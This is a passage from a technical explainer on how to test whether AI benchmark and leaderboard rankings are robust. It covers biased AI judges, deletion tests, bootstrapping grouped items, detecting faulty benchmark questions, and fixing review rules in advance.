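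A biased judge can have the same effect. If A and B are equally good but A writes longer answers, a judge who favors length might give A 600 of 1,000 votes. Putting B ahead would then take 201 deletions, as in the earlier 600-to-400 example. To find the bias, the analyst needs other evidence, such as verdicts from a second judge or from the same judge with the answers in reverse order.

*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of evidence for Lit2Test, a benchmark on which models read four related papers and propose an experiment. An AI judge compared 1,200 pairs of proposals, each in both orders. In 250 pairs, its two verdicts differed or at least one was a tie. GPT-5.2 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 90 to 38 in the comparisons where the judge picked the same winner in both orders. Putting Claude ahead on those 128 comparisons alone would take 53 deletions.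 But the judge was inconsistent on another 72 comparisons between the two models, and awarding all of these to Claude would put it ahead by 110 to 90.

That is also a worst case, but it changes only verdicts that the analyst already had reason to doubt. A second AI judge from a different model family ranked the four models in the same order. Of the 39 consistent comparisons with a clear human majority, people agreed with the first judge in 34. These checks make a fault specific to one judge less likely, although the human sample was small.

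### Deletions that match a real choice

A deletion is more informative about real use when it removes something that a designer or user might have left out, such as a topic, a source of questions or a whole benchmark. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 items in the running example are about law, and A has 24 more correct answers than B on those items but four fewer on the other 900. Removing the law items puts B ahead by four. This takes nearly five times as many deletions as the minimum of 21, but the result is useful to anyone whose work does not involve law.

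A benchmark with 20 topics also allows only 20 single-topic deletions, so the analyst can report them all instead of picking the most damaging one. The same approach works for a leaderboard that pools questions from several exams or votes from several websites.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, removed a whole benchmark from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six benchmark scores for each of 4,576 models. They chose MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in 14 subjects, because it seemed redundant. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.96 with those on BIG-Bench Hard, another of the six. The leading model still fell to fourth place.

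Most of the ranking changed little. The rank correlation between the old and new rankings implies that about 2.7 percent of model pairs changed order, and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. However, 1,477 of the 4,576 models moved by more than 100 places, which is possible because many models have similar scores.

The correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.96 across models of every size but 0.88 among those with at least 30 billion parameters, so the benchmarks are less interchangeable for larger models. This may help explain how removing a seemingly redundant benchmark could change which model ranks first.

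An analyst can also change how much each benchmark counts without removing any. When Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 sets of random weights, the leader changed in 38 percent of them, and 23 models ranked first at least once. When the weights were close to equal, the leader changed in 12 percent of sets. The original leader ranked 441st on the mathematics benchmark, so the mathematics score is more useful than the average to someone who mainly needs a model for mathematics.

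Parupudi's study provides another example. Removing TruthfulQA, one of its four benchmarks, reduced the number of models that could reach first place from four to three, because mixtral-8x7b lost its only win. This removal was worth trying regardless of its effect on the ranking, because the correct answer to every TruthfulQA item came first in the original order of the options.

### Resampling related items together

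Removing each group in turn works well when there are only a few. When there are many, such as hundreds of prompts with several votes each, the analyst can use the bootstrap to estimate how much the ranking would vary with a new set of groups. Deleting a random 1 percent of the data would understate this variation.

The bootstrap should draw whole groups, keeping all the votes on one prompt or all the questions about one passage together. Drawing related votes separately makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

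If votes fall into groups of equal size m, and any two votes in the same group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the votes were independent. In the earlier example of 80 items with 42 votes each, a correlation of only 0.05 would multiply the variance by 3.05 and make the intervals about 1.75 times as wide.

Lit2Test has 200 contexts, each a set of four papers, and each context produces six comparisons among the four models. The six comparisons in a context share the same papers and proposals. Wang and colleagues first resampled the 1,200 comparisons separately, then resampled the 200 contexts, keeping each context's six comparisons together. The second method made the 95 percent intervals for the models' scores 11 to 27 percent wider. The width of GPT-5.2's interval rose from 0.268 to 0.299, and that of GLM-5's from 0.245 to 0.311.

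The four models ranked in the same order in all 10,000 samples under both methods, because the gaps between their scores were large compared with the intervals. But every sample reused the same judge's verdicts, so this agreement is not evidence that the judge was unbiased.

### Inspecting the removed items

The items that the deletion test removes can suggest why one model leads. The analyst should check whether they share something, such as a topic, an author, a language or a single voter. If most come from one source, the next step is to remove everything from that source, including the items that favour B.

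The list of removed items needs a comparison set, because someone who reads only the two votes that decided first place on Chatbot Arena cannot tell whether other votes are just as odd. The analyst can mix the removed items with similar ones that favour B, hide the models' names and ask reviewers to mark any faults. If reviewers find faults in six of 20 removed items and in five of 20 comparison items, faulty questions probably don't explain A's lead.

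Inspecting the removed items can also reveal a shared error that can't be seen from the count alone. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) gives an example from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, in which the grading software accepted "$7" for one question but marked "$7.00" wrong. An analyst who finds this fault in one removed item should check the whole benchmark for it, since a model that always writes prices with two decimal places may have lost credit on many other items.

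### Faulty questions and real disagreement

The deletion list is a poor guide to which questions are faulty, because a better model will often correctly answer questions that a worse one gets wrong. Truong and colleagues instead use every model's result on every item, and assume that a model's total score summarizes its ability. Under that assumption, stronger models should be more likely to get each valid item right, and results on any two valid items should tend to be positively correlated. An item that weak models answer correctly and strong models miss doesn't fit this pattern and is worth checking.

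They ranked items by three statistics of this kind, and no single one found every fault on GSM8K. For the main review, they used each item's average correlation with all the others. Experts then inspected the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks for ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys, and grading that rejects correct answers.

On the benchmark where the method worked best, experts confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 items, a precision of 84 percent. This figure should be compared with the share of all items that are faulty. In a separate check of the first 100 GSM8K questions, people judged about 30 to be invalid, nearly all because of grading, so picking GSM8K questions at random might reach a precision of about 30 percent.

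Correcting such faults can greatly change a ranking. According to Stanford AI Lab, DeepSeek-R1 moved from the third-lowest score on GSM8K to the second-highest after researchers revised the benchmark.

The method needs results from many different models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. The method may also miss an error that affects most items in the same way, because it compares each item with the rest of the benchmark.

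An item with a low correlation may still be valid. The method assumes that the benchmark measures one main ability, but a model can be strong in one subject and weak in another. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between scores on MATH and on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, among 188 well-known models, but about +0.5 across all 4,576 models. In a benchmark that combined the two, a valid item could therefore look suspicious or normal depending on which models the analyst included.

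Dropping every item with a low correlation may also make a ranking depend more on the harness. Parupudi found that the items that best separate strong models from weak ones were somewhat more likely to change result when the configuration changed (correlation 0.28).

When a question has an answer key, disagreement about the answer can reveal a fault in the question. Experts who reviewed medical questions found some that asked for the "second most common" case without naming a place or year, so several answers were defensible. Votes have no answer key, and a visitor who prefers a short, incomplete answer to a long, thorough one may just want a short answer. If an analyst deletes such votes because most people would disagree with them, the ranking no longer reflects how often people prefer each model, and the more popular models gain larger leads.

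### Choosing a rule before seeing who benefits

An analyst who looks for faults only among the items that favour A will usually weaken A's lead, even if faults are equally common on both sides. In the high-disagreement version of the running example, suppose 25 of the 190 items that only A answered correctly are faulty, as are 22 of the 170 that only B answered correctly. Removing all 47 leaves A ahead by 165 to 148. Removing only the 25 that favour A puts B ahead by 170 to 165, a reversal caused by the one-sided search even though every deleted item is faulty.

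To prevent this, the analyst should write down a rule before finding out how it affects the order:

- what counts as a fault, with examples;
- which items reviewers will examine, whether all of them, a random sample or those that a statistic for all the models picks out;
- the cutoff, if a statistic picks the items;
- whether to correct a faulty item or delete it;
- how to settle disagreements between reviewers.

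The cutoff should be fixed in advance, because an analyst who removes the 50 most suspicious items, then 60, then 70, and stops when B leads is again searching for a reversal. Reviewers should not know which model gave which answer. The rule must also apply to every model on the leaderboard.

Wang and colleagues similarly fix the judge and the rule for combining its verdicts for each version of Lit2Test. If they change either, they must rerun the whole benchmark as a new version.

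Removing faulty items will not necessarily raise the deletion count. Broderick and colleagues found that trimming extreme outcomes from cash transfer trial data did not always make a result harder to overturn. Model A may be only slightly better than model B even on a benchmark with no faulty items.

The analyst should publish the reason for each removal, along with the details that any deletion test should report. If B leads after the analyst applies the rule to every item, the new order should replace the old one, because the rule would have removed the same items whichever model gained.
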